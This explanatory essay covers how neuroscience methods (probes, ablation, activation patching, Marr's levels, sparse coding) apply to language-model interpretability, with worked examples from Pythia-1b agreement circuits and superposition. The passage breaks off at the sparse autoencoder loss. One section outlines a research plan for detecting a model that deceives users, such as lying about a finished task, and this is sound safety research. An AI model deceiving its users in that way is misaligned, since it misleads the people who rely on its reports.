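# Using neuroscience methods to measure the internal structure of language models

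## What is there to measure inside a language model?

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes how probable each possible next word is. Engineers choose the network's layout and training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers, called parameters, that determine what the network does with a given text. So the people who build a model can read every parameter and still be unable to explain how it arrives at an answer. Interpretability research tries to find such explanations, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the state of the field.

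Neuroscientists have faced a version of this problem for much longer. They infer what an animal is looking at from the activity of its nerve cells, compare the patterns that different stimuli evoke, and disable a region to see what fails. Many of these methods work on a language model almost unchanged because the data take the same form, a table of how strongly each unit responded to each stimulus. Barez and colleagues trace sparse autoencoders, a common tool for splitting a model's activity into readable parts, to work in the 1990s on how the visual cortex encodes images. Whether a borrowed method's results mean the same thing in a language model depends on what there is to measure there, and a single short sentence is enough to show most of it.

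### From "The keys to the cabinet" to "are"

After the words "The keys to the cabinet", the correct next word is "are", although the nearest noun is singular. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) use this example in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* to introduce their study of Pythia-1b, an openly available model from 2023 with about a billion parameters. Pythia-1b is far smaller than current commercial models but has the same basic design, the transformer.

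Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This text gives five. A lookup table supplies each token with a vector, here a list of 2,048 numbers, and this vector is the start of the token's *residual stream*. Everything the model does afterwards consists of adding to it. Barez and colleagues write the stream after layer $\ell$ as a running sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

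Here $h_0$ is the starting vector, $a_k$ is what the attention heads of layer $k$ add, and $m_k$ is what that layer's multi-layer perceptron (MLP) adds. The formula leaves out some rescaling.

Attention heads carry information between tokens. Pythia-1b has eight in each of its 16 layers. A head computes a query, a key and a value from each token's stream (these keys are unrelated to the word "keys" in the example sentence). It multiplies the query at "cabinet" by the key of each token up to that point, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream at "cabinet". Because nothing else in a transformer moves information between tokens' streams, anything the stream at "cabinet" contains about the plural "keys" must have come through attention, either directly or through the tokens in between.

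The MLP works on one token at a time. It expands the 2,048 numbers to 8,192 hidden values, applies a nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result back to 2,048 numbers, which it adds to the stream. The hidden values are the model's *neurons*. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a head that brings "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into the same stream, where an MLP can then combine them into the name of the landmark.

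After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at "cabinet" into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can apply that matrix to a single component's contribution and see how much it raises or lowers the scores for "are" and "is".

All of this is open to recording. The sizes that Yao and colleagues give for Pythia-1b imply the following counts for the five-token text.

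| What one can record | How many numbers |
|---|---|
| Residual stream, at the start and after each layer | 174,080 |
| Attention weights of the 128 heads | 1,920 |
| Value outputs of the heads, 256 numbers each per token | 163,840 |
| Activations of the MLP neurons | 655,360 |
| Next-token probabilities at "cabinet" | one per vocabulary entry |

That is about a million numbers for five words, and they are of different kinds. The nonlinear function acts on each MLP neuron separately, so a single neuron is at least a natural unit to examine. Barez and colleagues point out that no such operation acts separately on each coordinate of the residual stream, so a meaningful quantity may lie along any direction there. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions.

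### Five meanings of "internal structure"

None of the million numbers is labeled "plural", but they may still contain that information. Whether they do is a question about content. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) studied this question in BERT, a 2018 model that fills in blanked-out words. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from activations, and could tell singular from plural almost perfectly at nouns and visible verbs in every layer. At a blanked-out verb, the probes found none of this information at the start and nearly all of it by the middle layers.

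If information is present in a model, we can also measure its geometry, or the shape it takes. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found that the outputs of one attention head in Google's Gemma 2B separate singular from plural subjects along a single direction. Adding that direction, computed from English sentences, to the head's output on Spanish sentences changed the predicted Spanish verb from singular to plural. Lasri and colleagues found that BERT, by contrast, encodes the number of nouns and the number of verbs along largely unrelated directions.

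Structure can also mean change over time. Activity develops from layer to layer and from token to token within a run, and the mechanisms that produce it change over training. Yao and colleagues followed Pythia-1b through 143,000 training steps. The model chose the right verb for both members of a singular-plural pair 99.0% of the time by step 2,000 and 94.8% of the time at the end. At first, two attention heads in the last layer carried most of the information used for this choice. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and it remained so.

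Researchers can also measure whether the components that handle agreement handle only agreement. The answer can depend on the size of the components they examine. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ranked components by importance on six tasks, none of them agreement, in five models. When they disabled the attention heads and MLP blocks that mattered most for one task, accuracy on that task fell only 0.7 percentage points further than when they disabled another task's set. (A second ranking method gave 5.4 points.) Sets of individual neurons were far more specific to their task, but they overlapped little between examples of the same task. The neurons common to at least half the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's set.

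Last comes cause, meaning which components the output depends on. No amount of recording settles that. It takes intervention.

### The same sentence at Marr's three levels

These questions are all about the inside of the machine, and the neuroscientist David Marr argued that one should not start there. He described an information-processing system at three levels, which are the *computational* level (what problem it solves), the level of *algorithm and representation* (what steps and encoding it uses) and the level of *implementation* (what physical parts carry out the steps). The usual example is a cash register. At the computational level, it adds. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, recount Marr's justification that shoppers expect the total not to depend on the order in which items are entered, and the rules of arithmetic guarantee this.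 At the level of algorithm and representation, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) explain that the register might use decimal, binary or Roman numerals, and with decimals it might add the last digits first and carry. At the level of implementation, an old register uses gears and a new one uses silicon.

Subject-verb agreement also raises a computational question and an algorithmic one. The computational question is whether the model picks the verb that matches the subject, including when a noun of the other number stands between them, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". Researchers can answer this from the model's outputs alone. The algorithmic question is how information about the subject's number reaches the verb. The model could produce "are" by keeping that information at "keys" until it predicts the verb and then retrieving it in one step, or by passing it along through the words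 in between.

Trained networks appear to differ in whether the verb gets information about the subject directly or through other words. When Lasri and colleagues blocked the verb position in BERT from attending directly to the subject, accuracy fell by about 10 points. It fell by up to 40 when they blocked every token from attending to the subject, so most of the information evidently reached the verb through other words. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained a two-layer model on artificial agreement sentences. Removing only the direct link from verb to subject reduced that model's accuracy to chance in three of four training runs.

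The implementation level concerns which heads and neurons carry out the computation. It can change with little effect on the computational level, as in the Pythia-1b drift, where the leading head changed but the behaviour hardly did. Behaviour is therefore weak evidence about the levels below it. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics in a debate over what language models can teach linguists, reports the same objection to comparisons with people. A model that matches human behaviour at the computational level does not necessarily share the human algorithm, let alone its implementation.

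### Recording from a brain and from a model

A neuroscientist trying to answer the lower two questions for a human reader would have only a small sample of data, determined partly by chance. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah notes that neuroscientists are limited in how many neurons they can record, which ones, and for how many stimuli. The recordings are noisy, so experimenters repeat a stimulus and average the responses, but the subject tires or learns, so the brain changes slightly between presentations. Researchers can rarely intervene directly in a human brain, and they mostly depend on surgery or injury for the opportunity.

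Researchers face almost none of these limits with a model they hold on their own machines. They can record every activation for millions of sentences, and change any activation or parameter and then undo the change. If they run the same sentence again, they get the same numbers, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares this to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on every neuron.

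Running the same sentence through a model again produces the same internal states, so it adds no evidence. Researchers have to get all their variation from different sentences, and a result is only as general as the set of sentences tested. Ku and colleagues note that outsiders cannot observe the internal states of proprietary models, so most independent work is limited to open models.

Even complete data about a system would not explain how it works. Researchers have mapped all the neurons in the worm *C. elegans* and their connections, but He and colleagues cite it as a case where the full map was not enough to describe how the nervous system produces the worm's behaviour. Researchers' freedom to intervene in language models sets these models apart from biological nervous systems more than the quantity of data does.

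### Ablation, activation patching and circuits

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution, usually in one of three ways. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. This is simple but crude, since zero has no special meaning inside the network and later layers may never have received it during training. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average over many inputs. Resample ablation substitutes its value on another input, which is at least a value that really occurs. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resample ablation delete only what varies across the chosen inputs. For example, replacing a head's output with its average over equal numbers of singular and plural sentences removes information about whether the subject is singular or plural, but keeps whatever all the sentences share, such as being in English.

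Yao and colleagues mean-ablated the layer-13 head in the final Pythia-1b. Their test sentences are built like the cabinet example ("The guard near the doctors"), and they measure the agreement gap $G$, the average natural logarithm of the ratio of the right verb's probability to the wrong verb's. In the intact model the gap is 3.48, so the right verb is typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. Ablating the head cut the gap to 1.15, which makes the right verb only about three times as probable. They express the loss as a share of the original gap, (3.48 − 1.15) / 3.48, and call the head 67% necessary.

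*Activation patching* replaces an activation with the one the model had on a different input, which the researcher picks so that only one thing differs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. In the present case, the researcher would run "The key to the cabinet" and save the activations, then run "The keys to the cabinet" with one activation overwritten by its saved counterpart, compare "is" and "are", and repeat this for every component of interest. When Yao and colleagues patched the output of the layer-13 head, the gap went from 3.48 to −1.25, and the model now favoured the wrong verb by more than three to one. A complete reversal would have been −3.48, so patching this head alone produced 68% of the full change. Nearly all of that effect came from one direction in the head's 256-dimensional output.

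The direction of the patch matters too. Suppose an output needs both A and B. Breaking either one spoils the output, but in a run where both are broken, restoring only one repairs nothing. If A or B alone is enough, restoring one repairs the output, while breaking one in a working run has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore stress that showing a part is necessary does not show that it is sufficient, or vice versa. Real models contain such redundancy, so a null result from ablation is weak evidence that a part plays no role. Some heads become active only when another fails, and by one estimate they cite, these backups compensate for about 70% of the lost effect. This may be why *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) found no circuit whose removal did much harm to agreement.

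A *circuit* is a small part of a network that is enough to reproduce its behaviour on a task. Formally, it is a subgraph of the model's computation, whose nodes are components and whose edges are the flow of information between them. Yao and colleagues found a circuit with 19 nodes: ten neurons at the subject that respond strongly to plurals, the layer-13 head, and eight neurons at the last token that affect the choice of verb. It is 78% necessary and 83% sufficient on a separate set of 192 sentence pairs with the same pattern as those used to find it, and 73% and 82% on 80 sentences from Wikipedia. These are high scores for 18 neurons out of more than 100,000, but the circuit is not the whole mechanism. Yao and colleagues picked and pruned the neurons partly by hand, a second head carries some of the signal, and the circuit fails when an adverb follows the last noun ("The guard near the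 doctors often").

### Information that is present and information that is used

A *representation*, in the sense relevant to both fields, is a pattern of activity that carries information about something and that later processing can use. A successful probe shows that the pattern carries the information. Showing that later processing can use it requires an intervention, because a pattern can carry information that later processing cannot use.

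The clearest demonstrations use toy tasks, where the right answer is known. Sharma and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, in which each closing bracket has to match the most recent one still open. Probes could read nesting depth from the residual stream, and on the harder versions of the task their predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. Erasing the directions the probes had found did not lower accuracy on those versions. But blocking attention to the matching bracket lowered accuracy on long-distance pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by about one point.

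Similar mismatches appear in larger models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analyzed a probe that reads from a language model's activations whether a statement is true. They found that the features most closely aligned with the probe need not be the ones that drive the model's answers. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. Probes recover little about the count from the object tokens' activations in the middle layers, yet patching those activations changes the model's answer. In the final layer, probes recover the count well from the same tokens, but patching them does not affect the answer.

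A model may still use information that an erasure test suggests is unused. In the bracket models, Sharma and colleagues first erased the directions for depth and distance from the residual stream as a whole, which showed only that the model could do without them at that point. When they intervened on the queries and keys instead, they found that depth and distance help determine where the model attends.

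## Why would neuroscientists and model builders work together, and who does?

Neuroscientists have long had to separate the information a brain contains from the information it uses. In mice, they can read what the animal is seeing or doing from nerve cells all over the brain, including areas that nobody has shown to affect its behaviour. He et al. count this distinction among the lessons that interpretability researchers could take from neuroscience instead of relearning them. In return, model builders can offer neuroscientists systems in which an experimenter can directly test whether the system uses a piece of information.

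Three papers from 2024 and 2025 argue that neuroscientists and model builders should work together. All three organise this work around Marr's levels and illustrate their arguments with existing studies. None tests whether a project run this way explains a model better than a project run the usual way.

### What three proposals would borrow

According to He and colleagues, interpretability researchers tend to start at too low a level, looking for the attention heads and neurons behind a behaviour before anyone has described the behaviour carefully. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow remarked in 1961 that a wing would be very puzzling to someone who did not know that birds fly, and He and colleagues see the same problem with a circuit whose function nobody has identified.

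Model builders could borrow neuroscientists' ways of studying behaviour. In psychophysics, experimenters use simplified, often unnatural stimuli to isolate one ability. In 2018, researchers tested image-recognition networks this way, using pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The networks relied more on texture than on shape, and the researchers reduced this bias by changing the training. Neuroethologists, by contrast, watch animals behave freely. The equivalent for a language model would be to study how it behaves with real users, find out, for example, which kinds of false statement are most common, and explain them.

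He and colleagues would also borrow neuroscientists' encoding models, which predict a brain area's activity from a description of the stimulus. Interpretability researchers rarely do the equivalent for a layer of a language model. If they predicted the layer's activations from every feature they already knew about, the unexplained variance would measure how much they still had to find.

In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) criticize many studies for stopping once they have located a component that affects the output. Explaining a mechanism also requires saying what each part does and how the parts together produce the result. Neuroscientists knew for a long time where the brain processes speech, but they understood the separate areas better only after working out what steps speech processing requires.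 Vilas and colleagues see a similar gap in work on how language models recall facts. Researchers found that middle MLP layers carry factual information, but finding the layer that carries a fact was a poor guide to where the fact can be edited.

Their remedy is to write the explanation out at every level, and they use a four-level version of the scheme that Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed in 1976. Factual recall is their running example. A fact is a triple of subject, relation and attribute, such as (France, capital, Paris), and a domain $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of such facts. With $\bot$ marking the blank, the computational problem is

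$$(S, R, \bot) \;\longmapsto\; (S, R, A), \qquad (S, R, A) \in \mathcal{D}.$$

At the algorithmic level, one possibility is that the model raises the scores of attributes that go with "France", with "capital", and with the two together, then combines the scores and picks the highest. Lyon would gain from "France" and Berlin from "capital", but Paris would gain from all three. A level between algorithm and implementation lists the basic operations that the algorithm needs. Here that could be a memory of paired vectors, in which one vector detects a pattern and the other supplies the associated information. At the implementation level, both MLP and attention layers can hold such a memory.

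Writing all this down produces testable predictions. For instance, certain vectors in an MLP's first matrix should respond strongly to the subject's tokens, and the matching vectors in its second matrix should raise the scores of that subject's attributes. Vilas and colleagues want researchers to put such predictions through *severe tests*, a term from the philosophy of statistics for tests that would probably expose a wrong hypothesis. An untrained network should not pass the same test, and researchers should try their methods on systems whose design they already know.

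Ku and colleagues begin with the training objective, which is what a model's builders understand best about it. A model trained to predict the next token should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. They cite experiments on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. It counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 and 17% of the time when there were 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. It decoded a simple cipher correctly in 51% of cases when the message was a likely sentence and in 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. Those scores are now out of date, and developers also train current models heavily by reinforcement learning, so the same analysis today would have to start from more than one objective.

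The letter-counting experiment needed only the model's answers, so outsiders can also run it on closed commercial models. Ku and colleagues borrow methods from cognitive psychology for the same reason. Psychologists who don't trust what people say about their own attitudes measure associations between words instead. GPT-4 warned against stereotypes when researchers asked it whether women are bad managers, but when they asked it to assign words to "Julia" or "Ben", it tended to give Julia "home" and "wedding" and Ben "office" and "salary". The word test is evidence of an association that direct questions miss, but it doesn't show where in the network the association sits or how the model uses it.

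The proposals differ most over how much we can learn about a network from its training objective. He and colleagues accept that a network's builders specify its objective, but because of the texture result they doubt that this tells us what the network has learned to do. Vilas and colleagues think that even good behaviour doesn't establish what it has learned. A network that separates animals from objects may represent animals as an abstract category, or it may rely on the backgrounds that animals tend to appear against. In practice the positions are compatible, because the objective can be used to predict a strange pattern of errors, like the one with 29 and 30, even though it doesn't define factual recall or any other particular capacity.

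### Deception at three levels

He and colleagues work through the example of a model that deceives its users, which AI developers care about a great deal. At the computational level, researchers would first define what counts as deception in such a system, since a false answer may be a mistake. They would then build tests for deception and run them while varying the prompts, the training data and the fine-tuning (further training after the first round). The aim is a theory that predicts when a given model will deceive.

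At the algorithmic level, the researchers would compare the activations behind deceptive and honest answers, layer by layer, to find where a triggering input changes the model's processing. They would also want to know whether the same procedure produces every kind of deception. If behavioural tests had found both bluffing in a game and lying to a user about a finished task, a probe trained on the bluffs might fail on the lies, and the researchers would know to check for that before trusting the probe.

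The last step is to look for the circuits. A model that deceives may have to keep track of what is true, what the user currently believes, and its own aim. Each of these has to be searched for separately, and each could be in a few components or spread across the network. A researcher who skipped the first two steps and found components that are more active during deception would have trouble saying which of the three those components track.

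Neuroscientists' own work on lying is a reason for caution, because they have found areas of the prefrontal cortex that are active when people deceive but still debate whether those areas help cause deception. Magnetic stimulation of the brain can influence how often people choose to deceive, which is some causal evidence. He et al. offer the three-level study of deception as a plan, so it shows how researchers could divide the work, but not yet that dividing it this way helps.

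### What each side brings

Neuroscientists and psychologists bring skill in designing comparisons. To find brain areas involved in seeing faces, they show people faces and then objects, and look for areas that respond more to the faces. To show that two functions are separate, they look for a *double dissociation*, in which damage to area A impairs function X but not Y, and damage to area B impairs Y but not X. A single dissociation is weaker evidence, because Y may just be easier than X. In Li and Subramani's experiment on a language model, disabling one task's components harmed other tasks almost as much, which is close to a failed double dissociation.

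Neuroscientists also bring theories of what a system has to compute to do things like understand speech or choose between rewards. Research on rewards has influenced both fields. Computer scientists developed temporal difference learning, a method of learning from errors in predicted reward, largely for planning problems. It then became a successful account of how animals learn, and neuroscientists found nerve cells that signal such errors.

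People who build models know the architecture and can change it. They can retrain a network on altered data to see whether a mechanism still develops, which can't be done with a human brain. Because they have the weights, they can design a probe that reads a layer the way the next component does, whereas a neuroscientist has to guess how one brain area reads another. They also supply the software for patching and ablation at scale and, if they work at an AI company, access to models that outsiders can only query.

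The three proposals were already written by people with a mix of these skills. The paper by He and colleagues includes two MIT interpretability researchers, Wes Gurnee and Stephen Casper, and its senior authors, Anna Ivanova and Grace Lindsay, study both brains and networks. Vilas and colleagues come from a neuroscience institute in Frankfurt, a computer science department and a psychology department. Ku's co-authors include psychologists, computer scientists and a linguist. All of them listed university or research-institute affiliations, so these papers are poor evidence of what AI companies are willing to do.

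### Which way the projects run

Much of the work that joins AI to neuroscience uses models to explain brains, which is the opposite of the aim studied here. Brain-Score, a public ranking, rates models by how well they predict recorded neural responses. Other groups train large foundation models on neural data itself. Neuroscientists are divided over whether such models will help them understand the brain, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026). The Transmitter's *AI in neuroscience* includes a proposal to treat AI models as "model organisms", which researchers could perturb and evolve much as biologists do with flies and mice. That would require looking inside the models, but the goal would still be to explain the brain.

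The best-known partnerships involving companies also use models to study brains. Google researchers work with Uri Hasson's laboratory at Princeton and other university groups to compare the activations of speech and language models with the groups' recordings from electrodes in patients' brains. Microsoft researchers and university scientists have used language models to generate hypotheses about what a patch of cortex responds to, and then tested them on people in a scanner. In both cases the universities contribute the brain data and much of the neuroscience, and the company contributes expertise in models.

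At MIT, the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and the computer scientist Jacob Andreas have used language models to study what makes the brain's language areas respond. Fedorenko's group finds those areas in each person with a functional localizer, a test that compares responses to sentences with responses to a matched control. At EPFL in Lausanne, Martin Schrimpf, one of the creators of Brain-Score, and Antoine Bosselut, who leads a language-processing laboratory, have applied that localizer to language models to look for specialised units. Of these four partnerships, theirs most clearly uses a brain method to explain a model.

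A third kind of project uses ideas from the brain to build better AI, and does not have to measure anything inside a model. Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, called for investment in this kind of basic research to speed up AI development. Prominent neuroscientists wrote the paper with AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

One of them was David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs and has an appointment at Stanford. He discussed what each field might gain from the other in The Transmitter's interview *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026). The magazine's caption suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still offer AI insights in the long term. On that view, the immediate benefit goes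 from AI to neuroscience, the opposite of what the 2022 authors wanted to fund. This has little bearing on measurement, however, since a field can offer useful methods even when it has no new designs.

Neuroscientists have weak incentives to lend their methods to model builders. In 2026, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a video keynote at Cosyne, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience that drew 1,366 people to Lisbon. According to the blog post *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), by a neuroscientist who attended, Olah asked for help in understanding language models and said there were "two to three years" in which to influence the impact of AI. He argued that brains and language models both have neurons and that language models are easier to study, so researchers who cannot understand a language model probably cannot understand a brain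 either.

By this account, the talk was poorly received, and a hostile question drew applause. The blogger agrees with both of Olah's arguments but thinks he misjudged his audience. In the blogger's view, someone fascinated by intelligence in general could reasonably go into neuroscience ten years ago. Many such people have since left for AI, which has far more money, and those who stayed tend to want to understand animals and brains. This is one person's impression of one evening, but it would explain why so many partnerships focus on the brain.

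The two fields also judge success differently. Interpretability is part of an engineering discipline, so He and colleagues suggest that whatever helps people repair models or train better ones should count as understanding. Neuroscientists disagree about whether to value prediction, control or simplicity. Stanford's *Bridging the gap between AI and Neuroscience* describes a meeting where participants were surprised by how far apart the goals of AI scientists and brain scientists were. One of them, Druckmann, said that two fields cannot communicate well until they agree on which questions are interesting and what a good answer looks like, though he thought AI and neuroscience were getting closer on both.

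### Is there anything worth borrowing?

Neuroscientists have not explained the brain, so their methods may not explain a language model either. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay by a neuroscientist, argues that in the worst case, a complete account of a network's circuits requires a number of interventions that grows exponentially with the number of neurons, because one may have to silence every possible subset. Even the 128 attention heads of Pythia-1b have about $3 \times 10^{38}$ subsets. The essay adds that settling for an approximate account does not remove the difficulty. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience analyses to a microprocessor, which engineers understand completely, and failed to recover how it works.

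Finding a circuit is not necessarily as hard in practice as it is in the worst case. Yao and colleagues found a useful circuit for verb agreement without trying every subset, because they knew what information had to reach the verb and looked for it. Vilas and colleagues recommend using theory in this way to narrow the search. They also think researchers can learn from the failures of neuroscience. Some neuroscientists hoped that a complete wiring diagram of the brain would show how it thinks, and were disappointed, partly because circuits and functions rarely match one to one. Interpretability researchers who plan to catalogue every component of a model and work upwards should know this history. Still, this reply supports learning from neuroscientists' experience more than it supports using their tools, each of which must be tested on models whose workings are known.

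Another objection is that AI researchers have already reinvented whatever was useful in neuroscience. There is a lot of truth in this. A probe is what neuroscientists call a decoder, and a *polysemantic* neuron, one that responds to several unrelated things, has what they call mixed selectivity. AI researchers are even ahead in some respects. They routinely use activation patching, which is mostly impossible in brains, and He and colleagues suggest that neuroscientists could benefit from sparse autoencoders.

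But AI researchers have been selective in what they reinvented, taking up decoding and lesioning quickly while encoding models and careful behavioural work lagged behind. Even where both fields have the same tool, their researchers may know different things about it. Interpretability researchers tend to treat polysemantic neurons as an obstacle and try to separate the mixed signals. Neuroscientists have theoretical reasons to think that mixing makes a population of neurons more flexible, in which case a network would benefit from it even with neurons to spare. It is hard to say whether AI researchers would have reached the same ideas alone a few years later.

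The objection that brains and models differ too much is the hardest to answer in general. Real nerve cells exchange chemicals and come in many types, while a model's neuron computes a weighted sum and applies a simple function. Brains also learn from far fewer examples and may learn by different rules. He et al. point out that if the brain's learning rules act locally, they may produce more separate, specialised parts than a network's training does, so a method that looks for such parts could work well on brains and badly on models.

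Vilas and colleagues reply that, in principle, the two fields differ only at the level of implementation, which seems too strong. Evolution shaped brains to keep animals alive, and training shaped language models largely to predict text, so they differ at the computational level as well. For example, GPT-4 did much worse at decoding a cipher when the message was improbable, whereas a person who could decode the cipher would not. Comparing responses to two kinds of stimulus, however, requires no assumptions about chemistry or evolution, and it is as informative in a model as in a brain if the stimuli differ only in the intended way. Whether a neuroscience method suits language models therefore depends on the assumptions it requires about the system being measured.

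## Should neurons, directions or populations be the unit of measurement?

Before comparing a model's responses to two stimuli, a researcher has to choose a unit of measurement. It could be the activation of a single neuron, the position along a direction that combines many neurons, or the whole pattern across a layer. The same recording can look random in one unit and orderly in another. Neuroscientists debated this choice long before language models existed.

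### Single cells and populations in the brain

In 2021, David Barack and John Krakauer described two ways in which neuroscientists explain cognition. The *Sherringtonian* view explains cognition by what particular cells compute and how they connect. It is named after Charles Sherrington, who studied how reflexes pass from one nerve cell to the next. The *Hopfieldian* view explains cognition by the patterns of activity that a population of cells can produce and how the population's activity moves among them. It is named after John Hopfield, whose model networks store a memory as a stable pattern of activity across all their units. On this view, the particular cells that produce a pattern matter much less, and may differ from one brain to another.

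Interpretability researchers are divided in a similar way. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (Shou and Guan, 2026) matches the Sherringtonian view to circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders, and the Hopfieldian view to *representation engineering*, in which researchers find a direction for a concept in the activity of a whole layer and shift the activity along it.

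Their own study, of jealousy, is of the second kind. They used a language model to write 200 pairs of short scenarios for each concept. The scenarios in a pair differ in one respect, such as whether a rival does better than the protagonist. A concept's direction is a model's average activations on one version of the scenarios minus its average on the other. In eight open models, jealousy looked roughly like a weighted sum of two such concepts, the rival's superiority and the importance of the contest to the protagonist's self-image. Pushing activity along these directions changed the models' judgments of jealousy. The study didn't need to identify any neurons, so it leaves open which components compute the directions and which read them.

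The *grandmother cell* is the other extreme, a hypothetical neuron that fires when, and only when, you see or think of your grandmother. The name began as a joke in the 1960s, and most neuroscientists doubted that such cells existed, partly because losing one cell would then erase all memory of her. In 2005, researchers recording from epilepsy patients found a cell that responded to many different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to almost nothing else they showed. They later found that it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, who starred in the same television series. The researchers could show a patient only about a hundred pictures at a time, so they couldn't find out what else would activate the cell, whereas a language model's neuron can be tested on billions of words.

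Many other nerve cells, particularly in the prefrontal cortex, respond to mixtures, such as a certain picture during a certain task. This *mixed selectivity* makes individual cells harder to interpret, but it can be useful. Suppose an animal should respond to a light or a tone, but not to both together. One cell signals the light, $c$, and another the tone, $t$, each as 0 or 1. A downstream cell that fires when a fixed weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold can't get all four cases right from these two signals alone. It can if it also receives input from a third cell that fires only when light and tone coincide. The third cell's activity is $ct$, and the sum $c + t - 2ct$ is 1 in exactly the two cases where the animal should respond.

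### Three features in two dimensions

In models, too, some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, while others are polysemantic and respond to several. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which is an observation about neurons, from superposition, which is one explanation of it. In superposition, the network stores more features than it has neurons. But polysemanticity can also occur without superposition. If a network stores two features along the diagonals of a two-neuron space, both neurons respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

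The smallest example of superposition has three features in a space of two dimensions. Give each a direction, 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \qquad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

If the features have strengths $f_1, f_2, f_3$, the activation is $x = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + f_3 w_3$. To read a feature back, multiply $x$ by its direction. Since cos 120° = −0.5, each of the other features leaks in at minus half its strength:

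$$w_1 \cdot x = f_1 - \tfrac{1}{2} f_2 - \tfrac{1}{2} f_3$$

A nonlinear function that sets negative numbers to zero removes the leakage as long as the features come one at a time.

| Features present, at strength 1 | Raw readings | After setting negatives to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 (correct) |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 (both too weak) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 (all lost) |

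The three-way arrangement can have a lower error than storing two features perfectly and dropping the third, depending on how often features coincide. If each feature is independently present with probability $p$, dropping one gives an average squared error of $p$, while the three-way arrangement gives $1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$. For features present in 1% of inputs, that is 0.01 against 0.00015, so superposition reduces the error by a factor of about 66. For features present half the time, superposition is slightly worse, at 0.56 against 0.50. Real models have thousands of dimensions, which lets a network fit in far more directions than dimensions with much less overlap than 0.5.

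This theory is a problem for anyone who studies single neurons, because it implies that the mixture of features in any one neuron is close to an accident. Rotating all three directions by the same angle stores the features equally well but changes which of them each neuron responds to. The theory's predictions are also quite different from those of mixed selectivity, although the two fields describe the observation in nearly the same words. The light-and-tone cell mixes light and tone because their combination matters, so they must sometimes occur together, whereas under superposition the features best suited to share a neuron are those that almost never occur together.

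### From the visual cortex to the sparse autoencoder

If networks are in superposition, researchers need a way to find the hidden directions, and they adapted one from a theory of vision. Cells in the primary visual cortex respond to short edges at a particular place and angle. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field asked why evolution or learning would settle on edges. They had a computer search for a set of small patterns that it could combine, only a few at a time, to rebuild patches of nature photographs. The patterns it found were mostly short, tilted edges, much like those the cells respond to. This method, called *sparse coding*, became a standard account of early vision.

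The same method can also be applied to vectors of activations instead of patches of a photograph. In a 2023 Anthropic paper, Trenton Bricken and colleagues applied it to a small language model. Bricken's Harvard thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025), treats sparsity, in which few neurons fire at once, as a property shared by brains and AI systems.

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $f$, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

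$$f = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{pre}}$$

In the original version, $g$ sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one candidate feature direction. Olshausen and Field's procedure had to solve a fresh optimisation problem for every image, while the encoder is trained once and then gives its answer in a single step. Training minimises

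$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

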